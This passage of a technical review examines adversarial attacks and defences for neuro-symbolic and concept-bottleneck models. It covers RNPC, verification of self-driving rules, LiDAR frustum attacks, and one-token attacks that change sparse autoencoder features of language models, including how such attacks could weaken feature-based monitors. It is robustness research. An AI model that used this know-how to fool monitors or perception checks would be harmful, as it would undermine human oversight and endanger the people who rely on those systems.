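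When the attack changes two attributes, the outcome depends on which wrong values gain the probability. If both attributes are misread as 2, class 222 gets the remaining weight of 0.819, and RNPC corrects the input to the wrong code. If both are misread as 1, the most likely combination is 110, which belongs to neither neighbourhood. Class 222 then has almost no weight, so class 000 still wins after rescaling, even though its weight was only 0.181. To defeat RNPC, an attacker therefore needs to steer the attributes towards another class's code, because making them wrong is not enough.

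RNPC also runs faster. With five ten-valued attributes, an NPC evaluates the circuit on 100,000 combinations, whereas RNPC evaluates it only on the valid codes. On one such dataset with ten codes, processing time fell from 16.5 to 8.6 seconds. However, RNPC can't distinguish a misreading from a rare but genuine combination. It could treat a patient with an unusual set of findings as a common case with one error.

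### What the experiments measured

Chen and Zhao tested RNPC on four datasets. In two, each image combines several handwritten digits, and the task is to predict their sum. CelebA-Syn contains synthetic faces with eight attributes, such as hair colour and eyeglasses, and GTSRB-Sub contains German traffic signs. The attacks in the table target one attribute at a time, with a limit on the change to each pixel.

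| Dataset | Attributes | Classes | d | r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Add3 | 3 digits | 10 | 3 | 1 | RNPC well ahead of NPC at larger budgets |
| MNIST-Add5 | 5 digits | 7 | 5 | 2 | At ε = 0.11, RNPC above 80% and NPC below 40% |
| CelebA-Syn | 8 facial attributes | 10 | 4 | 1 | RNPC and NPC almost equal, both highly robust |
| GTSRB-Sub | Colour, shape, symbol, text | 4 | 3 | 1 | RNPC and NPC similar; their lead over other models fades at larger budgets |

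The percentages are adversarial accuracies. A budget of 0.11 allows a change of about 28 brightness levels out of 255. The comparison also included an ordinary concept bottleneck model (CBM) and a Deep Concept Reasoner, which learns logical rules over the concepts. On unaltered images, all four models were at least 98.5% accurate on every dataset, so RNPC gained robustness without a visible loss of accuracy.

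The attacks were projected gradient descent (PGD) under two norms and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for a small change that causes an error. On MNIST-Add5, PGD with changes of Euclidean norm up to 11 reduced NPC's accuracy to below 60%, while RNPC's stayed above 80%. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, NPC's accuracy declined there too, while RNPC's remained close to 100%. The Carlini–Wagner results are the weakest evidence of the three because each search took only ten optimisation steps of size 0.01.

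These results show that the part above the network can affect robustness. NPC and RNPC share every trained weight and differ only in how they combine the two outputs, yet their accuracies on MNIST-Add5 differ by more than 40 percentage points.

Chen and Zhao also varied the radius on MNIST-Add5. Adversarial accuracy was highest at r = 2, the value the formula gives. But RNPC still did substantially better than the other models at r = 0, where it counts only exact codes and corrects nothing. Part of its advantage therefore probably comes from ignoring the circuit's answers about combinations that never occur in training. At r = 5, every neighbourhood covers all combinations, so the image has no influence on the output and the model is perfectly robust but useless, as Theorem 3.4 permits. Accuracy was 29.9% both with and without an attack. A model that always answers 26 would be right about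 30% of the time, because three of the ten valid codes have digits that sum to 26.

### Classes that the designers had spaced apart

Error correction needs distance between the classes, and Chen and Zhao created it by generating or selecting only images whose attributes matched a short list of permitted combinations. In ordinary addition, the digits 6, 3 and 7 sum to 16, while 6, 3 and 8 sum to 17. These combinations differ in only one digit, so d = 1 and r = 0, and RNPC could not correct any errors.

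Each digit dataset has ten permitted combinations, and no two of them share a digit in the same position, so reading any one digit correctly is enough to identify the answer. A model that can exploit this redundancy should tolerate several misread digits, but few real tasks repeat the same information five times.

The full traffic-sign collection also has d = 1. Chen and Zhao raised d to 3 by selecting some of the signs and merging them into four groups: speed limits, priority roads, warnings and required directions. The model no longer has to tell a limit of 30 from a limit of 80, but an attacker might want to make a model confuse the two.

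Even after this change, RNPC had no clear advantage over NPC on the signs. An attack on one attribute greatly reduced accuracy on the others, although each attribute had its own small network. Chen and Zhao call this attack propagation and suggest that the networks had learned accidental associations. For example, every diamond-shaped sign in the data is white, so a network may use shape to decide colour. The attack then causes more than one error, which exceeds r = 1. The attributes of a sign also share the same pixels, whereas the digits occupy separate parts of the image. Medical findings are more like the signs, since the border, colour and texture of a skin lesion come from the same small area.

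Adversarial training reduced the problem by strengthening the neural component. At each step, Chen and Zhao attacked a randomly chosen attribute and trained the networks on both the altered and the original images. NPC and RNPC then outperformed the other models at every attack budget tested.

They also propose increasing the distance by repeating attributes. The codes 00 and 01 differ in one place, but repeating the second attribute turns them into 000 and 011, which differ in two. Repeating it once more gives a distance of 3 and a radius of 1. Repetition adds no protection if all the copies come from the same network output, because an attack that changes the output changes every copy. New attributes help only if the attacker can't corrupt their predictions together with those of the old ones.

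### The attack aimed at the final class

All the attacks that Chen and Zhao report try to cause wrong attribute predictions, and they reduced accuracy on the attacked digit to nearly 0%. But a real attacker usually wants a wrong decision, and the paper reports no end-to-end adaptive attack, one that maximises the error in RNPC's final class.

Such an attack would be easy to run. RNPC consists of sums and products of the network's probabilities, so software can compute the gradient of any class score with respect to the pixels. The attacker would choose a rival class and use PGD to increase the logarithm of its score relative to the correct class's. The gradient would automatically give more weight to attributes that move the reading towards the rival's codes.

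The difference could be large on MNIST-Add5. Each code has 856 combinations within two digits of it: the code itself, 45 with one wrong digit and 810 with two. Together, the ten codes cover 8,560 of the 100,000 combinations, or about 9%. An attack that changes digits without pushing them all toward the same code will usually produce a combination outside every neighbourhood, which reduces the correct class's weight but adds little to any other class's. This may be why RNPC outperformed the other models even when the attack covered all five digits.

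Attacking one digit at a time is an artificial restriction. The limit on changes applies to each pixel separately, so an attacker who alters one digit can alter the others just as much. When Chen and Zhao increased the number of attacked digits, every model's accuracy tended to fall. RNPC was up to 45% more accurate than the best alternative with one attacked digit on MNIST-Add3, and 37% more accurate with two attacked digits on MNIST-Add5. Beyond the radius, its lead tended to shrink.

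The accuracy of over 80% is therefore an upper limit on RNPC's accuracy against the best attacker within that budget. An end-to-end attack might lower the accuracy only slightly, since steering three digits towards the same rival code is harder than causing them to be misclassified, but the size of the drop has not been measured.

### The theoretical comparison of the two models

Chen and Zhao also argue mathematically that RNPC is more robust than NPC. Theorem 4.7 assumes that the network satisfies ε-differential privacy, a condition developed to protect individual records in a database. Here, it means that no change within the perturbation budget can multiply or divide the probability of any attribute value by more than e^ε. (This ε is separate from the perturbation budget.) With K attributes, the probability of a combination of values can then change by a factor of at most e^(Kε).

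The theorem bounds the change in RNPC's output by α = e^(Kε) − 1. The bound for NPC is α times half the number of attribute combinations. With five ten-valued attributes (K = 5) and ε = 0.1, the bounds are 0.65 for RNPC and about 32,000 for NPC. Chen and Zhao take this gap as a sign that NPC may be much less robust.

But RNPC's apparently exponential advantage comes from a loose bound for NPC. Total variation distance can never exceed 1, and the same assumption gives a much tighter bound for NPC. Every combination keeps at least a share e^(−Kε) of its original probability, so it loses at most 1 − e^(−Kε) of it. Total variation distance equals the total probability lost by the combinations that lose any, so it is also at most 1 − e^(−Kε). In the example this is 0.39, lower than RNPC's 0.65.

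Theorem 4.7 also states that both of its bounds can hold with equality at the same time. In the proof's example, the attack moves probability to combinations that previously had none. Differential privacy rules this out because it lets a probability change only by a bounded factor, and zero times any factor is still zero.

RNPC's own bound can be uninformative too, because it uses the largest relative change in any neighbourhood's weight. In the example with codes 000 and 222, suppose that before the attack each attribute has a 0.95 probability of being 0 and a 0.05 probability of being 2. If the attacker lowers one attribute's probability of being 0 to 0.1, the weight of 222's neighbourhood rises from 0.007 to 0.088. The relative change, and therefore the bound, is about 11, although the class probabilities move by only 0.08.

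Another theorem in the appendix shows that if every neighbourhood has a probability of at least c for every image, the bound for RNPC is at most 1/c times the bound for NPC. Neighbourhoods don't overlap, so with seven classes c can't exceed 1/7, and a well-trained network assigns the wrong classes far less probability than that. The theorem is therefore consistent with RNPC being many times less robust than NPC, and the evidence that RNPC is better comes from the experiments.

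One of those experiments tried to approximate the assumption by adding Gaussian noise to the images, and RNPC still outperformed NPC on all three datasets. However, Gaussian noise provides only an approximate form of differential privacy. For the digit images, the paper's formula gives a noise level of about 18.6, which is many times the brightness range if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The noise generally lowered adversarial accuracy, so adding it isn't a practical way to protect the model.

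### Proving that the network and the reasoner together are robust

Experiments can only show that particular attacks fail. In *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025) instead try to prove that no change to the input within a set limit can reverse the output of a neuro-symbolic system, one that combines a neural network with logical rules and probabilities.

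The main example concerns a self-driving car. One network estimates from a dashcam image whether there is a red light and whether there is a car in front. Another decides whether to brake or accelerate. The rules require the car to brake if there is a red light or a car in front, and to do exactly one of the two actions. If b, r and c are the probabilities of braking, a red light and a car in front, the probability that the rules hold is

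b + (1 − b)(1 − r)(1 − c).

With b = 0.7, r = 0.6 and c = 0.8, the probability is 0.724. The output counts as robust if the probability stays above 0.5 for every permitted change to the image.

Suppose an analysis of the networks shows that b stays between 0.6 and 0.8, r between 0.5 and 0.7, and c between 0.7 and 0.9. The formula is linear in each probability when the other two are fixed, so its minimum and maximum occur where each probability is at one end of its range. Checking all eight combinations of endpoints gives a range of 0.612 to 0.830. But each additional probability doubles the number of combinations, so n probabilities have 2ⁿ.

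Checking each corner can also take a lot of computation. The system generally has to add up the probabilities of all the situations in which the rules hold, and there may be exponentially many. Such counting problems belong to the complexity class #P. Manginas and colleagues show that finding the exact range is NP^#P-hard, which means roughly that it combines a search over exponentially many candidates with a counting problem for each one. The conference version, *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025), states instead that a yes-or-no version of the core computation is NP^PP-complete, which is more precise because it also limits how hard the problem can be.

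Developers can reduce the work by compiling the rules once into a circuit of additions, subtractions and multiplications. Compiling may be slow, but the circuit then evaluates each corner quickly. The number of corners is still exponential.

Manginas and colleagues avoid the search with interval bound propagation, which starts with a range for every pixel and computes a range for each layer's output that is certain to contain the true values. Since the compiled rules use only ordinary arithmetic, they can form the last layers of the same computation, and existing verification software can process the whole system.

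The resulting ranges are valid but often too wide. In the car example, interval arithmetic treats b (0.6 to 0.8) and 1 − b (0.2 to 0.4) as unrelated, which gives a range of 0.606 to 0.860, slightly wider than the exact one. The lower end is still above 0.5, so the proof succeeds. If it had fallen below 0.5, the method would have reached no conclusion.

In their first test, Manginas and colleagues used a network that recognises single digits with 98% accuracy, and a circuit that computes the probability of each possible sum. They compared their method with a hybrid that uses intervals for the network but an exact solver for the circuit. The budget in the table is 0.001.

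| Digits to add | Proved robust, intervals throughout | Proved robust, exact solver for the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.60% | 90.60% |
| 3 | 86.11% | 86.17% |
| 4 | 81.21% | 81.33% |
| 5 | 76.67% | 78.31% |

The simpler method loses very little here. Part of the decline with more digits is ordinary classification error, because a network that reads 98% of digits correctly reads all five correctly only about 90% of the time. The exact solver quickly became impractical. With a perturbation budget of 0.01 and five or six digits, the hybrid failed to finish any example in 72 hours. Marabou, an exact verifier, took an average of 314 seconds per image for the digit network alone.

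The driving test used 3,143 video frames of 240 by 320 pixels and two six-layer networks. Their accuracies were 97.2% for detecting objects and 96.3% for choosing an action. Each proof attempt took about 0.09 seconds.

| Budget per pixel | Frames proved robust |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.82% |
| 0.00005 | 92.68% |
| 0.0001 | 82.64% |
| 0.0005 | 6.21% |
| 0.001 | 0.00% |

If pixels run from 0 to 1, all of these budgets are smaller than one brightness level (about 0.004), so the certificates cover only changes that would be lost when the image is saved. The method proves nothing at 0.001, though this doesn't show that attacks of that size would succeed. The attacks on RNPC used budgets up to 110 times larger than 0.001. The certificates are weak because of the neural component, since the circuit for the driving rules is tiny and replacing the interval method with an exact solver for that part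 gave nearly identical results. Manginas and colleagues suggest tighter bounding methods and training that makes networks easier to verify.

### What it means for perception to satisfy the rules

The driving test checks whether the outputs of the two networks are consistent, which they can be even when both are wrong. Suppose the light is red, but an attack reduces the probabilities of a red light, a car in front and braking all to 0.05. The formula gives 0.05 + 0.95³ = 0.907, so the rules appear to hold with 91% probability while the car drives through the red light. A proof that the rules hold does not rule out this failure, but a proof that the correct action never changes would.

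Rules are more useful when they compare sources that an attacker can't easily control together. Hallyburton and Pajic (2025), in *Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception*, apply this idea to cars that use both a camera and LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses. They consider the frustum attack, which falsifies LiDAR data to make an object appear closer or further away along the camera's line of sight, so that it still lines up with the camera image. The attack can shift a vehicle's apparent position by more than 40 metres while its LiDAR and camera bounding boxes overlap by over 90% in the image. Certificates for small changes to each input value don't cover this attack, because it moves a complete, realistic object.

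The proposed defence builds a scene graph for each sensor, which lists the objects and relations such as "the van is in front of the truck". For LiDAR, simple geometric rules compute the relations from the detected positions. For the camera, a large pretrained model infers them from the image when prompted to build a scene graph. The first check compares each graph with rules about what is physically plausible. The second matches the objects in the two graphs and looks for relations that disagree.

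In a simulated street scene, the attack moved a van in the LiDAR data. The boxes still matched, but the two graphs had different relations between the van and a truck, which exposed the attack. Hallyburton and Pajic present this as a feasibility study. One scene isn't enough to estimate how often the check would detect an attack or how often it would raise a false alarm when the camera model misjudges a distance.

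They state that comparing sensors improves security if attackers cannot consistently compromise all of them at once. The camera graph comes from a neural network, so an attacker who can also alter the camera image might make the network output the same false relation. The two graphs would then match, and the check would raise no alarm.

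## Does a concept layer make a network more or less robust?

Chen and Zhao's experiments showed that the part of a model above its neural component can affect robustness. Researchers disagree about whether an ordinary concept layer helps. Some have found that concept bottleneck models (CBMs) resist attacks better than standard networks, while others argue that the extra layer gives attackers another target. The two main comparisons discussed here show no consistent advantage for either.

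### Evidence that concept models resist attacks better

*Exploring the Impact of Conceptual Bottlenecks on Adversarial Robustness* (Rasheed, Abdelhamid and colleagues, 2024) compares three models with the same layers: a CBM trained sequentially, a CBM trained jointly, and a standard network trained with class labels only. The comparison uses the ConceptMNIST digits and the CUB bird photographs. For the birds, g and h have the same design as in Koh and colleagues' model.

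The main attack was white-box projected gradient descent (PGD) with a limit ε on the change to each pixel.

| Dataset | Budget ε | Most accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| ConceptMNIST | No attack | Sequential, by a small margin |
| | Above 0.1 | Sequential, 2.15 points ahead of joint and 3.67 ahead of standard |
| CUB | No attack | Standard |
| | 0.0005 to 0.001 | Standard |
| | 0.005 | Sequential, 9.03 points ahead of joint and 10.7 ahead of standard |

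The attack budgets for the bird photographs are very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness level, and 0.005 is about 1.3 levels. Hoffmann and colleagues allowed 8 levels when they attacked prototype networks on the same photographs.

Adversarial training removed the sequential model's lead. The standard network was then about 9 points more accurate than the CBMs on attacked bird photographs, and it was also more robust to attack budgets not used in training. Its advantage on the digits was slight. Rasheed and colleagues also tested the adversarially trained models with the Carlini–Wagner attack and with DeepFool, which repeatedly steps towards the nearest estimated decision boundary. The standard network did best against both attacks on the birds, but results on the digits were mixed. The sequential model's lead on CUB was therefore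 shown only for one type of attack on models without adversarial training.

The digit results are also weak evidence about concepts, because ten of the concepts in ConceptMNIST are the digit labels themselves. The concept predictor g therefore already classifies the digits, and the head contributes little. When Rasheed and colleagues added concepts such as closed loops and intersection points, the joint model's adversarial accuracy rose sharply and then fluctuated. The standard network was the least accurate under attack throughout.

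### Does a bottleneck filter out the attack?

Rasheed and colleagues attribute the sequential model's greater robustness to g, which they argue discards variation irrelevant to the answer. They measure a model's vulnerability by the size of the gradient of its output with respect to the pixels. In a CBM, this gradient is the product of the gradients of g and h, and they argue that g's filtering must make it smaller than the gradient of a standard network.

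This conclusion doesn't follow from the mathematics. The same product describes the standard network, which in their experiments has the same g and h, including the narrow middle layer. Discarding information doesn't make a function less steep. A thresholded concept reduces an entire image to a single 0 or 1, but that value still jumps at the threshold. A smaller gradient doesn't guarantee robustness either. Halving every class score halves the gradient, but it also halves the margin, so an attacker needs the same change to the image.

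They also try to quantify the filtered information as H(Y | X, C) − H(Y | X), where H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about the answer Y that remains once the image X is known. But g computes the concepts C from X, so C adds no information once X is known, and the difference is always zero.

Concept labels could still help in another way, by steering g towards properties such as wing colour that are harder to fake than the faint textures a network might otherwise use. Rasheed and colleagues suggest that joint training weakens this benefit by letting less robust features reach the head. That would explain why the sequential model did better than the joint one, but they didn't measure which features each model used.

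### The argument that concepts add a target

A CBM can be attacked in more ways than a standard network. Sinha and Zhang distinguish three kinds of attack: changing the input to alter the decision, changing the input to alter the concepts, and changing the concept values to alter the decision. A standard network is exposed only to the first. Sinha and colleagues demonstrated the second by altering the reported concepts without changing the class.

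Sridhar emphasises the third. The concept layer has far fewer values than the image, and its values have names, so an attacker with domain knowledge can plan a meaningful change. One of his examples is changing the prediction from hawk to crane by replacing "curved beak" with "straight beak". However, he doesn't compare CBMs with standard networks. An attacker who can change only the pixels doesn't need the names, because PGD finds a damaging direction automatically. Changing concept values directly requires access to them, perhaps through the software that clinicians use to correct findings. The concept layer does give attackers additional targets, but that doesn't show that a CBM's decision is easier to change through the image.

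### Separating two kinds of change

Zhang and colleagues try to reconcile these findings by separating two kinds of change to an image. They use an image generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers (the latent vector) into a picture. They insert an encoder partway through the generator to convert its internal features into concepts, and a decoder to convert the concepts back. Each concept has two coordinates, one for "present" and one for "absent".

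A geometric change adds noise of Euclidean length up to ε to the latent vector, which alters the picture gradually. A semantic change picks τ concepts at random and swaps each concept's two coordinates before the generator finishes the picture. Both classifiers then receive the same altered picture.

For CUB, the generator had 15 concepts. The other dataset was RIVAL-10, which has about 26,000 photographs, ten easily distinguished classes and 18 attributes. The standard classifier was a ResNet-50. The concept model was a post-hoc CBM, which keeps the same pretrained network frozen and calculates concept values from its internal features.

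Zhang and colleagues recorded three quantities:

- The concept flip rate is the average number of the generator's concepts that change state.
- The prediction flip rate is the share of pictures whose predicted class changes.
- The decision function sensitivity is the average Euclidean distance between the CBM's concept values before and after the change.

They kept only the generated pictures to which both classifiers initially gave the same label, and treated that label as correct. The table gives the results for CUB, averaged over five random subsets of 200 pictures.

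| Change | Concept flip rate | Class flips, standard | Class flips, CBM | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.05 | 0.40 | 27.1% | 31.4% | 0.098 |
| ε = 0.1 | 0.79 | 42.2% | 46.6% | 0.086 |
| ε = 0.3 | 2.14 | 74.6% | 76.6% | 0.098 |
| ε = 0.5 | 3.15 | 86.3% | 87.8% | 0.098 |
| ε = 0.8 | 4.10 | 92.6% | 93.2% | 0.098 |
| 1 concept | 1 | 42.7% | 45.0% | 0.098 |
| 2 concepts | 2 | 58.4% | 60.9% | 0.073 |
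| 5 concepts | 5 | 77.7% | 80.1% | 0.032 |
| 10 concepts | 10 | 90.0% | 90.4% | 0.098 |

The CBM changed its prediction more often at every budget, but the differences are small. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two models were equally stable. With nine tests, one low p-value could easily arise by chance, so the Holm–Bonferroni correction multiplies the smallest p-value by nine, the next smallest by eight, and so on. After this correction, only the five-concept result stayed below the usual limit of 0.05.

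Even that result is less certain than it looks. The five subsets come from the same pool and can share pictures, so they aren't independent samples. Only the pictures differ between subsets, so the results don't show whether newly trained models would differ in the same way.

A flipped prediction may be correct. If the generator changes a bird's wing colour or beak shape, the new picture may show a different species, and a good classifier should then change its prediction. Zhang and colleagues have no true labels for the altered pictures, so the semantic flip rate counts both mistakes and justified changes.

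The distance that the CBM's own concept values moved predicted class changes better than the number of flipped concepts did. Noise of ε = 0.5 flipped 3.15 concepts on average, moved the concept values by 4.08, and changed 87.8% of the CBM's predictions. Flipping five concepts moved the values by 3.61 and changed 80.1% of predictions. This is consistent with a linear head, which responds to how far the concepts move along its weights rather than how many of them change.

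### Randomized smoothing in both spaces

Random changes can't show what the worst change of a given size would do. Zhang and colleagues therefore also used randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. If the noise on the latent vector is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the smoothed answer can't change within the radius

R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

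Here p_A is the probability of the most common class under noise, and p_B is the probability of the runner-up. Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

For example, let σ = 0.10, p_A = 0.90 and p_B = 0.05. Then Φ⁻¹(0.90) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.05) = −1.64, so R = 0.05 × 2.93 = 0.146. The formula assumes the worst possible arrangement of the classes. If the centre of the noise moves by a distance r, the top class still has a probability of at least Φ(1.28 − r/σ), and the runner-up has at most Φ(−1.64 + r/σ). At r = 0.146 both limits are 0.43, so beyond this distance the runner-up could win.

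Because p_A and p_B are unknown in practice, Zhang and colleagues estimated them from 1,000 noisy copies. The method uses a cautious lower bound for p_A and upper bound for p_B, and abstains when the vote is too close. In the CUB results, smoothed accuracy counts abstentions as errors, and the mean radius includes only correctly classified pictures.

| σ | Smoothed accuracy, standard | Smoothed accuracy, CBM | Mean radius, standard | Mean radius, CBM |
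|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 96.2% | 97.4% | 0.0228 | 0.0215 |
| 0.05 | 88.4% | 84.9% | 0.0747 | 0.0672 |
| 0.10 | 81.7% | 77.2% | 0.1034 | 0.0918 |
| 0.30 | 62.4% | 57.1% | 0.1263 | 0.1183 |

The standard network had the larger mean radius at every noise level. These radii measure distance between latent vectors, so they don't measure robustness to pixel changes that the generator can't produce.

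For concepts, the noise flips each of the generator's concepts independently with probability ρ, and the certificate is the number of flips that provably can't change the prediction. Suppose ρ = 0.10 and an attacker flips one concept. That concept had its original value in 90% of the noisy copies and now has it in 10%, so an outcome can become at most nine times as likely. If the winning class had 95% of the votes, the other classes together had 5% and can rise to at most 45%, so it still wins. If it had 94%, the others could reach 54% and the proof fails. Certifying one flip therefore requires the winning class to have more than 17/18 of the votes, or about 94.4%.

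Few bird pictures met this demanding condition. At ρ = 0.10, the mean certified number of flips was 0.002 for the standard network and 0.001 for the CBM. Each certified picture adds at least one flip to the total, so at most about one in 500 correctly classified pictures had any certificate. At values this low, the difference between the two models is meaningless.

On RIVAL-10, by contrast, both models were almost perfectly stable, and latent noise changed at most 0.02% of predictions. With ten classes, 1,000 unanimous votes at σ = 0.10 can certify a radius of at most about 0.251. In a version of the test with 27 concepts, the mean radius was 0.2513 for the standard network and 0.2511 for the CBM. Both models had reached this limit, so the test couldn't show which was more robust.

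### Deliberate attacks on the generated birds

Zhang and colleagues also ran APGD-CE, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, through the generator and the classifier together. Some attacks changed the latent vector and others changed the generator's concept values. The table gives adversarial accuracy on generated birds.

| Attack changes | Budget | Standard | CBM | Standard, smoothed | CBM, smoothed |
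|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent vector | 0.01 | 29.5% | 37.5% | 33.5% | 47.0% |
| | 0.03 | 8.0% | 23.5% | 16.5% | 33.5% |
| Concept values | 0.01 | 72.0% | 60.5% | 80.5% | 71.0% |
| | 0.03 | 44.0% | 41.0% | 58.5% | 55.5% |

The CBM was more robust than the standard network to attacks on the latent vector and less robust to attacks on the concepts. If each figure comes from 200 pictures, as elsewhere in the study, the 15.5-point lead in the second row is well beyond sampling error, but the 3-point gap in the last row is not. Smoothing improved adversarial accuracy in every case, but in the concept tests it lowered accuracy without an attack from 100% to 88.5% for the standard network and 82.5% for the CBM.

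Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which the bottleneck reduces the effect of geometric changes but opens "a new attack interface". The experiment supports the second claim less well, because the attack changed the generator's concepts, not the CBM's own concept layer, and both classifiers received only the finished picture. The result shows that this CBM was more sensitive to changes in named properties, which is partly what its designers want.

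The CBM's advantage against latent attacks is also hard to reconcile with the other latent results, where it changed its answer more often under random noise and had smaller certified radii. Random noise and a deliberate attack test different directions, so both findings could be correct. Alternatively, APGD-CE may have been less effective against the CBM. A second attack that doesn't rely on gradients could distinguish these explanations.

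### Similar classes and longer concept lists

Zhang and colleagues made RIVAL-10 harder by adding five or ten classes that were either similar or dissimilar to the original ten. Adding similar classes made both the standard ResNet-50 and the CBM less stable. With ten similar classes added and latent noise of ε = 0.5, the ResNet-50 changed its prediction for 9.9% of pictures and the CBM for 7.4%. The researchers conclude that bottlenecks are particularly useful when classes resemble each other.

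The same paper's results with another network contradict this. With a DenseNet-161 in place of the ResNet-50, the same test gave flip rates of 9.1% for the standard network and 12.2% for the CBM. The CBM also flipped more often on CUB, whose 200 bird species are among the most similar classes in these experiments.

Adding concepts had no consistent effect on robustness. The additional concepts for RIVAL-10 came from a language model. The table shows how often predictions changed when ten concepts were flipped.

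| Concepts available | Standard | CBM |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 5.79% | 5.74% |
| 27 | 9.42% | 9.29% |
| 36 | 2.65% | 3.11% |

The standard network has no concept layer, yet its flip rate varied as much as the CBM's, and the gap between the two classifiers never exceeded half a point. Most of the variation must therefore come from how the generator draws the flipped concepts.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a prototype network called PixPNet on CUB. It changed its prediction more often than the ResNet-50 in all four conditions, for example 28.7% of the time against 24.0% under latent noise of σ = 0.05.

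### Why the two studies don't settle the dispute

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to real photographs, to CBMs trained end to end, or to ordinary pixel attacks. These limits matter for the dispute because Rasheed and colleagues studied those attacks on real images and found the largest benefit in sequentially trained models. Experiments on a post-hoc CBM can't test whether training on concept labels gives the network more robust features, since the network is frozen before the concepts are added.

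The two studies therefore don't contradict each other, but neither explains the other's findings. Zhang and colleagues have shown that a concept layer's effect on robustness depends on how the image changes and on the underlying network. It is still unclear whether the advantage that Rasheed and colleagues found is real.

### Concepts extracted from language models

For text, a related question is whether a layer of readable concepts is less stable than the network beneath it. A sparse autoencoder converts a language model's internal activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. People or other models then name the features. The conversion is a single linear layer followed by a step that sets most values to zero. In this use, the autoencoder does not affect the language model's output.

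In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) attacked sparse autoencoder features in three open models, Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Llama3-8B. They allowed the attacker to replace one token (a word or part of a word) or add one at the end of the text. They used gradients to pick promising tokens, then tested them.

In the main experiments on Gemma2-9B, only about 20% to 30% of the most active features remained the same after an attack designed to change as many as possible. Another attack nearly doubled the overlap with the features of an unrelated text. Attempts to switch selected individual features on or off succeeded for more than 60% of them, and for about 90% when the aim was to switch them off. Attempts to switch on the features with the lowest activations consistently failed, probably because some of these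 features never respond to any input.

Li and colleagues trained linear classifiers, called probes, on the language model's activations to check whether the model itself had changed. Each probe detected one broad property, such as whether a prompt was harmful or a headline was about business. After the attacks, the share of cases the probes missed rose by 0 to 4.5 percentage points. The named features changed far more than the broad content the probes measured.

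This suggests that a readable layer can be more fragile than the network it describes, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The attacks were designed to change the autoencoder's features and never targeted the probes, which might also be vulnerable to a one-token attack. The probes also had a much easier task, since each made one yes-or-no judgement, while the autoencoder's score depended on the exact set of active features.

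Some of the instability occurs without an attacker. When another language model replaced one word with a synonym, the overlap with the original features fell to between 66% and 73%, but none of the selected individual features switched on or off. A monitor that depends on one well-chosen feature may therefore be less affected by ordinary rewording than one that uses the whole list, although it could still fail against a deliberate attack.

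### How a weak attack can make a bottleneck look robust

A concept layer can interfere with an attack without making the model more robust. In many CBMs, each soft concept value c is the logistic function of a score. The gradient that reaches the pixels through the concept includes the slope of this function, c(1 − c), as a factor.

| Score | Concept value | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
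| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0066 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 |
| 20 | Rounds to 1 | Computed as 0 |

At a score of 20, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the concept value to exactly 1, so the computed gradient is zero. A small change to the image might still lower the score from 20 to −5, but PGD can't use a zero gradient to find that change. If only some concepts have scores this extreme, PGD follows the gradient of the others, even if they barely affect the decision. Thresholded concepts cause the same problem at every score.

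Hidden gradients of this kind could partly explain the pattern that Rasheed and colleagues found. Sequential training fits g only to concept labels of 0 and 1, which encourages extreme scores. Their joint model for birds weighted the concept error by only 0.01, so its scores may have been less extreme and its gradients more useful. This is only a possible explanation, because they don't report the slopes. They also don't state how many steps PGD took or whether it started from several random points.

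Several checks can reveal the problem:

- Increase the budget until the attacker can replace the whole image. Adversarial accuracy should fall to zero or close to it, and if it doesn't, the attack is failing.
- Add steps and random starting points until accuracy stops falling.
- Try attacks that use no gradients, and reuse images that fooled a standard network. If either works better than the white-box attack, the white-box attack is too weak.
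- Compute gradients from the concept scores before the logistic function or threshold. The attacker can use the head's weights to choose a list of concepts that would change the decision, then run PGD on g to produce it.

### A comparison that would give a clear answer

A fair test would compare four models trained from the same pretrained network: an ordinary classifier, a classifier with a narrow middle layer but no concept labels, a sequential CBM and a joint CBM. The second model would separate the effect of the narrow layer from that of the labels. Each model would need several training runs with and without adversarial training, and attacks on real test images should use the same budgets for every model.

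The attacks should be adaptive, with separate versions that target the final class and the concepts. Researchers would then report class accuracy and concept accuracy for the same attacked images, along with accuracy before the attack. Class and concept accuracy are both needed because an attack can change the concepts without changing the class, or change the class without changing the thresholded concepts.

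The test also needs enough images. With 200 separate images per model and accuracies near 50%, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, which is larger than most of the gaps between the flip rates above. With 5,000 images per model, the standard error falls to about 1 point. If the sequential CBM still led under these conditions and the narrow network without concept labels did not, the labels would be the likely cause.

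## Why interpretability is not security

A model can be interpretable without being secure, and vice versa. Interpretability is whether a person can follow the model's decisions, so it depends on who reads the model. Security concerns what an adversary can make the model do, which depends on the threat model.

| | Resists the stated attacker | Fails against the stated attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | A short list of rules applied to court records that the defendant can't alter | ProtoPNet on bird photographs, with an adversarial accuracy of 0% |
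| Not interpretable | A deep network with a robustness certificate that covers the attacker's budget | A standard traffic-sign network |

In *Attack logics, not outputs*, Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) used projected gradient descent (PGD) to attack such a traffic-sign network, a VGG-16. The attack reduced its F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1, from 0.88 to 0.00. The rule list would move to the right-hand column if the attacker could bribe the clerk who enters the records to falsify them.

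### Rudin's case for interpretable models

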